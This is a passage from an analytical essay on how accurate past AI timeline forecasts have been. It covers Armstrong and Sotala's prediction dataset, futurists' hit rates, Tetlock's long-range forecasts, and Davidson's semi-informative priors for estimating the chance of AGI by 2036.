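The Archive also quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 was "confident" that exponential growth would produce computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010. According to Muehlhauser, Moravec's forecasts from this period were estimates of when computing power would match the human brain's. Computing power grew roughly as Moravec expected, but computers still lacked humanlike abilities in 2010.

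In 1970, the journalist Brad Darrach wrote in *Life* magazine that Marvin Minsky of MIT expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in "three to eight years", but Minsky may never have said this. He vehemently denied it, and another researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Minsky later claimed to have agreed at the time with a colleague's estimate of four to four hundred years, but Muehlhauser found no trace of Minsky endorsing it before 1981. The Archive includes the *Life* quotation without mentioning the dispute. Minsky was too optimistic in any case, because he wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

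### Ninety-five predictions and a spreadsheet error

Counting past forecasts is better than quoting a few, because anyone can pick quotations to suit an argument. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then called the Singularity Institute, paid two researchers to search the literature since 1950 for predictions about AI. They found 257, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala analyzed these 95 in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012).

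Armstrong converted each statement to a single year, using rules he gives in the post that released the data (Armstrong's *AI timeline prediction data*). He took the midpoint of a range, or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50% chance. He counted each survey as one prediction and used the median expert's answer. If a forecast was about AI somewhat below or far above human level, he used its date unchanged. The hardest statements to convert were ones like "within thirty years", which could mean a range with its midpoint 15 years away or a date 30 years away, and he read the source to decide. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* notes that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" can end up 50 years apart under these rules, although people probably mean much the same by them. The 95 predictions include Armstrong's own from 2007 that AI would arrive in 2207, which he had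 already abandoned when he released the data.

Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 of the 95 predictions as expert. Of these, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). Experts' dates often differed by fifty years. Fifteen of the 95 predictions had already failed, and these had given similar time spans. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts predicted the date of AI no better than non-experts. This fitted earlier research, which had found that experts do badly when they get no feedback on their guesses.

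Resemblance to failed predictions is poor evidence against a forecast, because the resemblance is only in how far away they put human-level AI. A 2012 prediction that it was 20 years away looks just like the failed ones, but will be exactly right if human-level AI arrives in 2032.

The comparison of experts with non-experts had a worse problem. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column showing who was an expert. One column showed how each person had reached their prediction, and it labelled exactly 62 predictions "expert authority", which seems to have meant an expert's unexplained intuition or a layperson's reliance on experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had apparently misread this column.

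Kurzweil, Moravec, Good and two others were counted as both experts and non-experts, depending on whether they had given reasons on a particular occasion. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter was counted as a non-expert, while Darrach, a journalist from *Life*, was counted as an expert. Grace found only about ten obviously wrong labels, plus about thirty entries doubtful for other reasons, but these were enough to make the comparison between the two groups useless.

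Armstrong then compared four groups properly:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups clearly differ, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". People who think AGI is near are presumably more likely to choose to work on it, so the difference doesn't show that AGI researchers know more. The preference for dates a couple of decades away remains after the correction, but it is strongest among AGI researchers and futurists and weak among other AI researchers.

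AI Impacts also cleaned the data, leaving 65 predictions. It removed duplicates, surveys, entries that weren't about general AI, and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and it added some that were missing. The median date under Armstrong's rules stayed at 2030. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date for AGI researchers was 18 years earlier than for other AI researchers. People who volunteered a prediction in public also tended to name dates about a decade earlier than similar people who answered surveys, probably because people with exciting views are keener to publish them.

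The data contain even fewer than 65 separate opinions. Muehlhauser found that 18 of the predictions came from one close-knit group of futurists who had been talking to each other since the 1990s, and 23 from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Another five came from the earliest AI scientists. People from other social circles might have named quite different dates.

### What computer scientists expected in 1972

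A 1972 poll is the best evidence that not all early experts were wildly optimistic. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) reported the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. According to Muehlhauser, 27% expected "adult human level" intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years.

The median answer was 50 years, or 2022. Grace (2015) points out in *Michie and overoptimism* that this is longer than the thirty to forty years most later surveys found, although these scientists had seen far fewer failures. The form seems to have offered only five choices, so some people who would have said 35 years may have picked 50. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, very little is known about how the poll worked, or even whether Michie ran it. Michie wrote that an objective basis for such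 forecasts was "lacking at present", and presented the answers only as samples of opinion.

The 42% who expected more than 50 years were right. AI at adult human level didn't exist in 1992, when the shortest of these forecasts ran out, or in 2022. Yet the poll barely affected the usual story about early AI forecasts. Sixty-three people answered this question, while MIRI's data contained only eleven other predictions from before 1980. Since Armstrong's rules turned each survey into one prediction, the 63 answers counted for no more than one enthusiast's remark. (They seem to have gone in twice by accident, under different names.)

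The early optimism was real, but it came mainly from a few prominent people who wrote about it, and experts did not keep predicting for seventy years that human-level AI was twenty years away. Muehlhauser puts the peak of the optimism between 1956 and 1973. The search done for MIRI found only three individual predictions of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, two of them Moravec's. AI drew much excitement in the early 1980s, but Muehlhauser thinks it was mostly about "expert systems", programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in one narrow field.

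### Why every expired date is a miss

Even if the early forecasters had all been as bad as their reputation, we could learn very little from their failures about when AGI will arrive, because AGI can arrive for the first time only once, and until it does, every forecast whose date has passed is wrong.

All 15 predictions that had expired by 2012 would have been wrong whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2080. The record of 0 out of 15 is equally probable either way, so its likelihood ratio between those dates is 1. A thousand failed predictions would leave the ratio at 1, since they would show only that more people had been making predictions. The absence of AGI in 2012 did rule out every earlier date, but people could observe that absence without checking any predictions.

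A record of missed forecasts can mislead, as it did in computer chess. By the end of 1996, every forecast date for a computer world champion that had already passed was wrong, including Simon's. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, so it was a mistake to conclude from those misses that the milestone must be far off.

For the same reason, readers can't conclude from the failed predictions that forecasters are usually too early. Until the milestone arrives, the only dates known to be wrong are those that were too early. Under Armstrong's rules, half of the predictions in the AI Impacts data named 2030 or later. If human-level AI arrives in 2029, at least half of those forecasters will have been too late, even though every miss so far was too early. Readers also can't correct today's dates by the usual size of the error, as in the earlier example of an expert whose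 dates run three years early. Simon's deadline was at least four decades too early, but nobody can say how much more until machines can do all human work.

A missed forecast is evidence about the forecaster's judgment. Suppose that in 1965 one forecaster gave AGI a 90% chance of arriving by 1985 and another gave it 20%. The first then saw a 10% chance of reaching 1985 without AGI and the second saw an 80% chance, so the absence of AGI in 1985 favored the more cautious forecaster by 8 to 1. This is a good reason to distrust the confident forecaster's next prediction, and anyone else's prediction based on the same reasoning.

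However, the fifteen missed forecasts aren't independent tests of human foresight. Several early researchers believed that great chess playing drew on the same principles as all other intelligent behavior, so a machine that mastered chess would nearly have mastered thinking. If that was why they expected AI soon, their forecasts all failed because of the same mistake. That mistake would count against a forecaster today only if their date depends on a similar assumption, such as that an AI that does well on coding tests can do most other work.

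### Lists of failures and lists of one-year predictions

The success rate of AI forecasts in a published collection depends on which forecasts its compilers include. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions, for example, lets visitors filter entries by only two statuses, "falsified" and "open". It has no category for predictions that came true, so its success rate will always be zero. It is a good source of examples of overconfidence, but it can't show how common overconfidence is.

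The Archive also grades some forecasts harshly. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years. The Archive marks this as false because the number of radiologists in the United States has grown. Hinton's advice was plainly bad, but the number of radiologists doesn't show whether AI reads scans better than they do. Another entry gives a 1996 passage by Yudkowsky a deadline of 2021, although the quoted text contains no calendar date.

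The State of AI Report records its predictions before anyone knows the outcomes, so its list isn't a selection of famous failures. In July 2026, its record was 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses, a strict hit rate of 53%. Grading ten more predictions that fall lowered the rate to 48%. The success rate of a collection of AI forecasts can therefore be zero or about half, depending on how the forecasts were chosen.

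Even the 48% rate depends on judgment. A partial hit is a prediction that was right about the direction but failed a specific condition, perhaps because the event was larger or smaller than predicted or a different company was responsible. Counting partial hits as full ones would raise the rate to 67%. The team grades itself and advises readers to treat the partials "with appropriate suspicion". With half credit for partials, its score has varied from 44% for the 2018 predictions to 75% for the 2019 ones, so one year's result is weak evidence of the team's ability.

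These predictions also cover only whether an event will happen within a year. Most AGI forecasts cover much longer periods, so records of long-range technology predictions may be a better comparison.

### Long-range predictions about other technologies

In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, examined how well thoughtful people predict technology decades ahead. To avoid choosing people famous for being right, he picked the science fiction novelists Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, sometimes called the "Big Three", and considered only their nonfiction.

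Arb Research spent about eight weeks on the project. It collected 475 files, roughly a third of the three writers' nonfiction, and searched them for predictions. With help from contractors, it judged whether each prediction had come true and how hard it had been to make at the time, on a scale from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). It also offered critics $5 for every spreadsheet cell they persuaded it to change.

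These are the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead, leaving out the ambiguous ones:

| | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All predictions | 23 of 52 (44%) | 129 of 277 (47%) | 19 of 60 (32%) |
| About what technology can do | 11 of 15 (73%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 34 (41%) |
| Difficult (4 or 5 on the scale) | 10 of 21 (48%) | 14 of 24 (58%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |
| Difficult, about technology, with a definite date | 5 of 6 | 6 of 11 | 0 of 1 |

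In 1964, Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use telephone screens to study documents and read books. He also expected ground vehicles to increasingly travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke expected robot explorers "dotted all over Mars" by about 1983. Heinlein predicted in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold and in another that they would conquer it, so one of the two predictions had to come true.

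Karnofsky concludes that Asimov was impressive, Clarke solid and Heinlein bad, and that the three were "mediocre" as a group but not hopeless. That seems fair, but the table has weaknesses as a record of dated forecasts. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the average horizon of the writer's dated ones. Only 18 of the unambiguous predictions were difficult, about technology and definitely dated. Eleven of those came true, but a few different judgments could easily change that result. Another 69 predictions across all three writers were too ambiguous to call, and counting them as misses would lower the overall rate from 44% to 37%.

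Judging a prediction's difficulty is even harder, because the judges already know what happened. In 1964, for example, Clarke predicted that satellites would let people contact friends anywhere on Earth without knowing their location. Arb first rated this as difficult and later lowered the rating, but Karnofsky disagreed and found it more impressive than the predictions that kept the higher rating.

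The inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions were less accurate for 2019 than for 2009. Karnofsky reports that a 2013 project graded the predictions about 2009 and found about as many true or weakly true as false or weakly false. A 2020 follow-up graded the predictions about 2019 and found 52% flatly false, with almost three times as many false or weakly false as true or weakly true. The longer horizon is probably only part of the reason. Kurzweil's predictions all reflect one person's view of how fast computing changes the world, and if he overestimates that speed, many of them fail together.

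### One hit rate and two verdicts

Reviewers can agree about how many predictions came true and still disagree about how good the forecaster was. In the 1960s, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, one of the best-known works of professional futurism. A 2002 assessment judged about 45% of its forecasts accurate. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016), Muehlhauser concludes that Kahn and Wiener were grossly overconfident, because he reads them as 90–95% sure of their forecasts. Karnofsky concludes from the same 45% that they made interesting predictions that had a reasonable chance of being right.

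They are answering different questions, and both are probably right. Brier scores, where lower is better, show how much the confidence matters. Someone who gives every forecast a 90% chance when 45% come true has an average score of 0.45. Giving every forecast a 50% chance, which takes no knowledge, would score 0.25, and giving 45% would score only slightly better. Yet a list of forecasts about specific inventions, nearly half of which came true, could have been very useful to someone planning in 1967, as long as that person ignored how confident it sounded.

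Other reviews of long-range forecasts have found accuracy rates of 37% and 76%, but these are hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for better studies of forecasts ten or more years ahead, commissioned one, and found it difficult to learn much from any of them.

Many of the old forecasts are too vague to grade. One from 1964 was that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of "reliable". Others are precise but hard to check. A 1980 forecast was that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but the available sources had no figures for exactly that year. Forecasters rarely stated how confident they were, and they often had little reason to care about accuracy because nobody planned to check.

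In most cases, Muehlhauser also had no baseline for comparison, such as the guesses of ordinary educated people or a straight continuation of the trend. Without one, a hit rate of 45% is hard to judge, because a simple baseline might have reached 10% or 60%.

### Forecasts of nuclear weapons and borders

One later study has fixed questions, stated probabilities and a baseline. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The forecasters estimated the probability that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and back the claim with a test explosion. In 1997, they also estimated the probability that particular borders would change.

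On nuclear weapons, specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034 and other forecasters had 0.057. Both did better than the score of about 0.078 from always stating the overall base rate, which nobody could have known in advance. Specialists therefore knew something useful, even 25 years ahead. On borders, specialists (0.097) and other forecasters (0.092) did about equally well, and both did better than the base rate's 0.128. Errors on borders also grew about 2.5 times as fast as errors on nuclear weapons as forecasts looked further ahead.

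This is good evidence that some forecasts beyond a few years have value. But the study was small, with 13 forecasters in 1988, four of them specialists, and 34 in 1997. They could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues also deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters "a sporting chance".

The task also differs from dating AGI because the forecasters were judging about twenty countries that might get nuclear weapons, and did well mainly by telling the likely ones from the unlikely ones. Someone can know that Pakistan is more likely than Sweden to get nuclear weapons without having any idea when. AGI is a single case, so a forecaster has to get the timing right.

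Tetlock and colleagues also checked how much the scores depended on luck by recalculating them as if history had gone differently. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had become a nuclear power by 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. One event can therefore change how good the same forecasts look, and for AGI there will be only one such event to score.

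### Which record applies to a forecast of AGI

The same study shows how easily the choice of reference class can change a base rate. Of the 21 candidates on the 1997 list, two declared themselves nuclear powers within 25 years, or about 10%. If the list had included all 200 or so countries, the same two would have given a rate of 1%. The shorter list is more informative, because adding countries like Iceland and Fiji provides no information about Pakistan's chances. But choosing the plausible candidates in advance was already a kind of forecast.

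A reader who wants a base rate for a claim like "AGI by 2030" has at least as much freedom:

| Reference class | Came true | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predictions of human-level AI that had expired by 2012 | 0 of 15 | Armstrong and Sotala |
| Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2019 | about 1 in 4 | Karnofsky |
| Long-range predictions by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein | 44% | Karnofsky |
| Forecasts in *The Year 2000* | about 45% | Karnofsky |
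| One-year predictions about AI | 48% | State of AI Report |
| The science fiction writers' difficult, dated predictions about technology | 11 of 18 | Karnofsky |

A skeptic will tend to choose the top row and an enthusiast the bottom one. The top row is about AGI, the relevant milestone, but its rate had to be zero. Most predictions in the other rows, where any rate was possible, concern far smaller changes.

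None of the rows gives a success rate for naming the exact year of a breakthrough. Asimov's prediction about telephone screens was a hit because they existed in 2014, and it would still have been a hit if they had first appeared in 1990. It is more like "AGI by 2030" than "AGI in 2030", which had probabilities of 28% and 6% in the earlier example with an 8% hazard rate. People who quote a futurist's hit rate in support of an exact year are therefore relying on success at a much easier task.

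Karnofsky argues that forecasts of advanced AI deserve more trust than those of science fiction writers, who mostly guessed without preparation. AI forecasters have surveyed hundreds of researchers, spent thousands of hours on reports, practiced calibration and stated probabilities. This work should help somewhat, but readers can't assume that more effort makes a date proportionally more accurate. Cotra's report was among the most careful of these efforts, and changing one input still moved its date by about a decade.

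The records do justify less confidence, both that AI will arrive by a given date and that it won't. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that people should dramatically increase their uncertainty about any date for AI. That conclusion holds despite the error in their spreadsheet because it doesn't depend on who was an expert. If people who sound 90% sure about technology decades ahead are right about half the time, a reader should doubt someone who is 90% sure that AGI will arrive by 2035, and should equally doubt someone who is 90% sure that it won't arrive by 2060.

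A forecaster's specific reasons can be better evidence than any of these rates. In 1965, when few failed AI predictions were on record, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the methods AI researchers were using would not lead to general intelligence. Muehlhauser, who has read the original report, thinks Dreyfus was largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. AI researchers hardly responded, and when they did, they often misrepresented the argument. Muehlhauser guesses he would have found it persuasive at the time, but admits he might have dismissed it because the experts did, or might never have read a philosopher's critique of computer science.

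## Estimating the chance of the milestone itself from base rates

Readers can also estimate the chance of AGI without using any forecasts. Success rates of past forecasts don't help with this, because they describe forecasters rather than the technology. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. Davidson imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field at Dartmouth. Each year, this person learns only how many people research AI, how much computing power they use, and that nobody has built AGI. The probability this person should assign to AGI is a prior, formed before looking at what AI systems can do.

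### Laplace's rule of succession

The simplest prior comes from Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how sure people should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. For AGI, suppose that each year of research is a trial with the same unknown chance *p* of success. Laplace's rule treats every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start. The chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so failures make high values of *p* less credible. After *n* failures, the chance of success at the next trial is the average of the values of *p*, weighted by how credible they still are:

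∫ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* / ∫ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1 / (*n* + 2), with both integrals running from 0 to 1

This is the same answer as if the person had seen one success and one failure before the first real trial, and then *n* more failures.

From 1956 to the end of 2026, 70 years passed without AGI, so the rule gives it a 1 in 72 chance of arriving in 2027. The chance of ten more years without AGI is 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 71/81. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is therefore 12%.

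That number depends heavily on the start date. Someone could argue for starting in 2000, around when computing power comparable to a human brain's became affordable, which would make the chance 27%. Starting from the industrial revolution, say in 1800, would make it 4%.

The estimate can also depend on the length of a trial. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine two seismologists who have watched a region for a decade without seeing an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single trial and gives a 1/3 chance of an earthquake in the next decade. The other counts ten yearly trials and gets 10/21, or 48%. Nothing about earthquakes makes a year a better unit than a decade. The choice matters much less as the record gets longer. In 1956, the rule would have given AGI a 50% chance within ten years using ten-year trials, 91% using yearly trials and 99%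 using monthly ones. After 70 years without AGI, it gives 11% with ten-year trials and 12.5% with monthly ones.

Sevilla and Erdil remove this problem by making the trials infinitely short. If something hasn't happened in *T* years, the chance that it doesn't happen in the next *t* years is 1/(1 + *t*/*T*). The formula gives the same answer in months as in years, but it still gives anything that hasn't happened for *T* years an even chance of happening in the next *T*. Davidson shows how unreasonable this can be with the example of a new building that has stood for a month. Nobody should give it an even chance of coming down within another month, because people know that buildings usually last much longer.

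People also knew in 1956 that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. Laplace's rule leaves this out, so the only evidence it counts against AGI arriving next year is that AGI hasn't arrived yet.

### Starting from a lower chance

Davidson keeps the structure of the rule but replaces the initial 50% with a much smaller chance, *f*. If *f* is 1/300, it is as if the person had already seen one success and 299 failures. After *n* real failures, there has been one success in 1/*f* + *n* observations, so:

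chance at the next trial = 1 / (1/*f* + *n*)

The chances of failure cancel as before, which gives:

chance within the next *k* trials = *k* / (1/*f* + *n* + *k* − 1)

Davidson wrote after 64 failed years, with 16 left until the end of 2036. With *f* = 1/300, the formula gives 16/379, or 4.2%, and with *f* = 1/50 it gives 16/129, or 12%. Both match the report. Here are the results for the end of 2026, after 70 failed years and with ten left:

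| *f* | Chance of AGI in 2027 | Chance by the end of 2036 | Davidson's figure for 2036, as of 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 in 72 | 12% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 1 in 120 | 7.8% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 1 in 170 | 5.6% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 1 in 370 | 2.6% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1 in 1,070 | 0.9% | 1.5% |

The figures for 2036 have fallen since 2020 almost entirely because fewer years remain. With *f* = 1/300, six more years of failure lowered the yearly chance only from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370. The table gives little support to the argument that AGI must be far away because researchers have tried for 70 years and failed. An estimate below 1% for 2036 comes mainly from assuming that, as of 1956, AGI would take many centuries.

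A low *f* also makes the start date matter less. With *f* = 1/300, Davidson's 4.2% becomes 4.8% if the count starts in 2000. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to make work easier, would reduce the chance to 0.2% if every year counts equally. But technology changed very slowly in ancient times. When Davidson weights each year by how much technology advanced, the whole period before 1956 is worth only 139 modern years, and the chance is 3.1%.

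### Where *f* comes from

Davidson chose *f* by comparing AGI with four reference classes:

| Reference class | Reasoning | *f* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | A cautious reading gives a 25% chance of success within 100 years, and an optimistic one gives 50% within 50 years | 1/300 to 1/50 |
| Transformative technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | There are perhaps ten, and a high *f* for each would predict an implausible number of successes per decade | below 1/100 |
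| Technologies that transformed work and society | History has had about two | below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | An open conjecture has had about a 1 in 170 chance of a solution each year | about 1/170 |

Davidson considers the class of ambitious research goals the most informative. It contains 11 successes, with a median time to completion of 75 years. A list of successes leaves out the fields that failed, and the cautious reading is an attempt to correct for that. Mathematical conjectures have the best data but are the least like AGI, and their rate comes from a time when people did nearly all the work. Davidson settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as the best single guess, and called all of these arguments "fairly weak".

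Technologies that people forecast for decades would be another natural reference class. Davidson proposes listing the technologies that seemed wildly ambitious when people predicted them between 1850 and 1920 and counting how many arrived, but does not carry out this exercise.

A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a summary of the method, objects that a "first trial" has no clear meaning, let alone a sensible probability, and calls the whole approach useless. That seems too harsh. Choosing *f* = 1/300 amounts to believing that a field like this has about a 25% chance of succeeding in its first century, and someone can believe that regardless of what happened in 1956. But *f* is then no more precise than that belief.

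*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* raises a better objection, which also applies to Davidson's version. Technology builds on itself, so the chance of success should rise over time, but the formula makes it fall every year. Davidson tested versions in which researchers must complete several steps in order. In these, the yearly chance starts near zero, rises for a few decades and then slowly declines. After about 50 years, their results are within a factor of two of the simple version's, provided both give AGI the same chance of arriving in the first century. The results are close because the person in isolation doesn't know how many steps remain, and there could be only one.

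### Counting research and computing power

Counting each year as one trial gives 1957 the same weight as 2020, though far more people worked on AI in 2020. Davidson therefore repeated the calculation, defining a trial first as a 1% increase in all the research ever done on AI, and then as a 1% increase in the most computing power anyone has used to train one system. Percentages make sense because nobody knows, even to within several orders of magnitude, how much research or computing power AGI needs.

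Davidson's central estimate for 2036 was 4% with yearly trials, 8% with research trials and 15% with computing trials. AI research was growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research overall, so each year contained more trials than a typical field would get.

Computing power has grown even faster. On Davidson's figures, its price fell by 11 orders of magnitude between 1956 and 2020, while spending on the largest training run rose from $1 (an assumption) to $4.6 million. Together, these changes mean that computing power grew about 1.9-fold a year. In the data that Crox used to update the biological anchors model, computing power grew 3.6-fold a year from 2020 to 2025, so a recent year contains about twice as many trials as an average earlier one. If each year since 2020 counts as two trials and *f* stays at 1/300, the chance of AGI in the next ten years rises from 2.6%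 to about 5%. Davidson's 15% was higher partly because it covered 16 years and partly because it gave half its weight to versions that start counting from a recent date.

To combine the versions, Davidson gave 30% weight to each kind of trial and 10% to AGI being impossible. Davidson then used Bayes' rule to adjust the weights for the absence of AGI by 2020, which shifted weight away from versions that had assigned a higher probability to AGI by then.

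The final estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%. Davidson calculated that this would fall to 4.6% if 2025 ended without AGI, as it did.

### Several classes fit

Davidson chose the reference classes, but somebody else could choose others, and whatever happens, someone can say afterward that it resembled their class. Yudkowsky calls this kind of argument "reference class tennis" in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010). One LessWrong writer had classed self-improving AI with beliefs that a new world is coming, which have supposedly never come true. The economist Robin Hanson had compared it with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which began a period of faster growth, and estimated that in the next such period the economy would double every week or two. Yudkowsky said that, if forced to choose a comparison, he would choose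 the origin of life.

Yudkowsky accepts that base rates work well for some questions, but not for when AGI will arrive. In one study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which they said was also when they had usually finished similar work. Last year's essays are about as similar to this year's as they are to one another, so past finishing times are a good guide to the next one. The invention of farming and the invention of AGI differ far too much for the same method to work. Yudkowsky had already told Hanson in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005) that there "is no outside view of when AI will arrive".

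Hanson replied under the 2010 essay that he had never tried to end the discussion with one projection. He argued that every argument about AI relies on abstractions, including Yudkowsky's "intelligence" and "self-improving", and that people should compare how well grounded those abstractions are. His reply is fair because a forecaster who rejects every reference class must still rely on other assumptions, which may be no better tested.

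"Outside view" originally meant predicting from a reference class and ignoring the details of the case. Kokotajlo's *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) objects that people had also come to use it for extending trends, deferring to experts, and feeling that a claim sounds like science fiction. Kokotajlo guesses that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class, so people were trusting methods with little evidence behind them because they shared a name with one that works. The post recommends dropping the term and naming the method, and gives Davidson's four classes as an example of the original meaning. One reviewer thought this went too far, because a term can be useful even if people misuse it.

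Kokotajlo uses "analogy" for a comparison with fewer cases or looser similarities. By that standard, much of Davidson's evidence is analogy too, including the comparison with only two economic transformations. The reference classes are still useful for ruling out extreme priors, since it would be hard to find a reasonable comparison that gave AGI either a 50% or a one-in-a-million chance in its first year. But no class is clearly the right one for choosing a prior between 1/1000 and 1/50, and the chance of AGI by 2036 changes about eightfold across that range.

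### How evidence overrides the prior

Davidson meant the prior to be a starting point, to be updated on evidence about what AI can do. A 2.6% chance is odds of about 1 to 37, so reaching 50% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 37. A ratio of 3 would raise the chance only to 7.5%, and a ratio of 10 would raise it to 21%. From the 7.8% prior, a ratio of 12 is enough to reach 50%.

A ratio of 37 sounds enormous, but it is easier to reach than it looks, because most of this prior is spread over the distant future. With *f* = 1/300, there is a 79% chance that AGI arrives more than a century from now. Today's AI would be very surprising if that were true. In this table, the likelihoods in the third column are invented:

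| When AGI arrives | Prior chance | Chance that AI would be this capable by 2026 | Chance after seeing today's AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By the end of 2036 | 2.6% | 50% | 33% |
| 2037 to 2126 | 19% | 10% | 47% |
| After 2126 | 79% | 1% | 20% |

The same likelihoods raise the 0.9% prior to 22% and the 7.8% prior to 47%. Two people whose estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036 first differed by a factor of eight would therefore end up differing by a factor of about two.

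Evidence that AGI is less than a century away isn't enough to make it likely by 2036. Ruling out every date after 2126 would raise the 2.6% only to 12%. Getting from there to 50% would take evidence that is seven times as probable if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it arrives between then and 2126. An AI that writes good essays probably isn't such evidence, since it could easily exist 40 years before AGI. Measurements of how fast AI is improving are much more relevant.

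### Which evidence from 2025 and 2026 counts

METR's time horizons are the best-known measurements of that kind. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Scott Alexander relies on their exponential growth, on related benchmarks, and on a sense that AI's grasp of its situation is improving about as fast. He gives a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045 that AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. That implies roughly 55% by 2036, so someone starting from 2.6% would need a likelihood ratio of about 44 to agree. Alexander's milestone is easier than Davidson's, so its prior should be somewhat higher and the ratio lower. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave answers that imply about 20% by 2039, which needs a ratio of only about 7. Much of the disagreement between Alexander and the panel may therefore be about how strongly today's AI suggests that AGI is near.

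METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before is also relevant, because it affects how much progress to expect in the next ten years. In 2021, Davidson expected evidence about AI's abilities to *lower* the chance of AGI in the next few years, and named scientific research among the things AI was nowhere near doing as well as people. METR now thinks AI is the main cause of the faster research at Anthropic, so this kind of evidence now mostly raises the chance.

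Some evidence could still move the date later. Alexander mentions a shortage of computing power around 2028, the possibility that AI needs a better way to keep learning than writing notes to itself, and the difficulty of improving at the top of the human range, where there is less to learn from. If time horizons stopped growing for two years, the likelihood ratio for AGI by 2036 would fall a lot. A year without AGI is much weaker evidence. With *f* = 1/300, not reaching AGI in 2027 would lower the yearly chance only from 1 in 370 to 1 in 371.

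Readers can also easily count the same evidence twice. Someone who begins with Davidson's computing trials has already raised the prior because computing power grows quickly, and shouldn't raise it again for that growth. A forecaster's date adds little if it is based on METR's graph and the reader has already used that graph. Time horizons, coding benchmarks and reports of faster research also overlap, so multiplying their likelihood ratios as if they were independent could make it far too easy to reach a combined ratio of 37.

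Davidson says that a prior like this isn't worth calculating when better information exists, such as an announced release date for the next iPhone, or a steady trend toward a known threshold, like the number of transistors on a chip. For AGI, people can now measure a trend in time horizons, but they disagree about how long a horizon AGI needs. Spending has also grown faster than Davidson's central estimate assumed. It put the cost of the largest training run at $1 billion by 2036, and a company has already spent more than that on one model. Counting only the years without AGI would miss this growth, because it treats 2026 the same as 1957.

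The prior is now most useful for dates far in the future, because current trends are little help in predicting what happens if they break. Alexander leaves a 25% chance that AGI comes after 2045, partly in case he is "fundamentally wrong about everything" and partly out of respect for people who expect AI to develop like an ordinary technology. Nobody can measure how much probability to leave for those cases, so a base rate from other ambitious research goals is a reasonable place to start. But somebody who still gives AGI a 2.6% chance by 2036 is implicitly claiming that the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning that AI this capable would be equally probable in 2026 whether AGI were near or centuries away.

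## How forecasts of AI made since 2021 have scored

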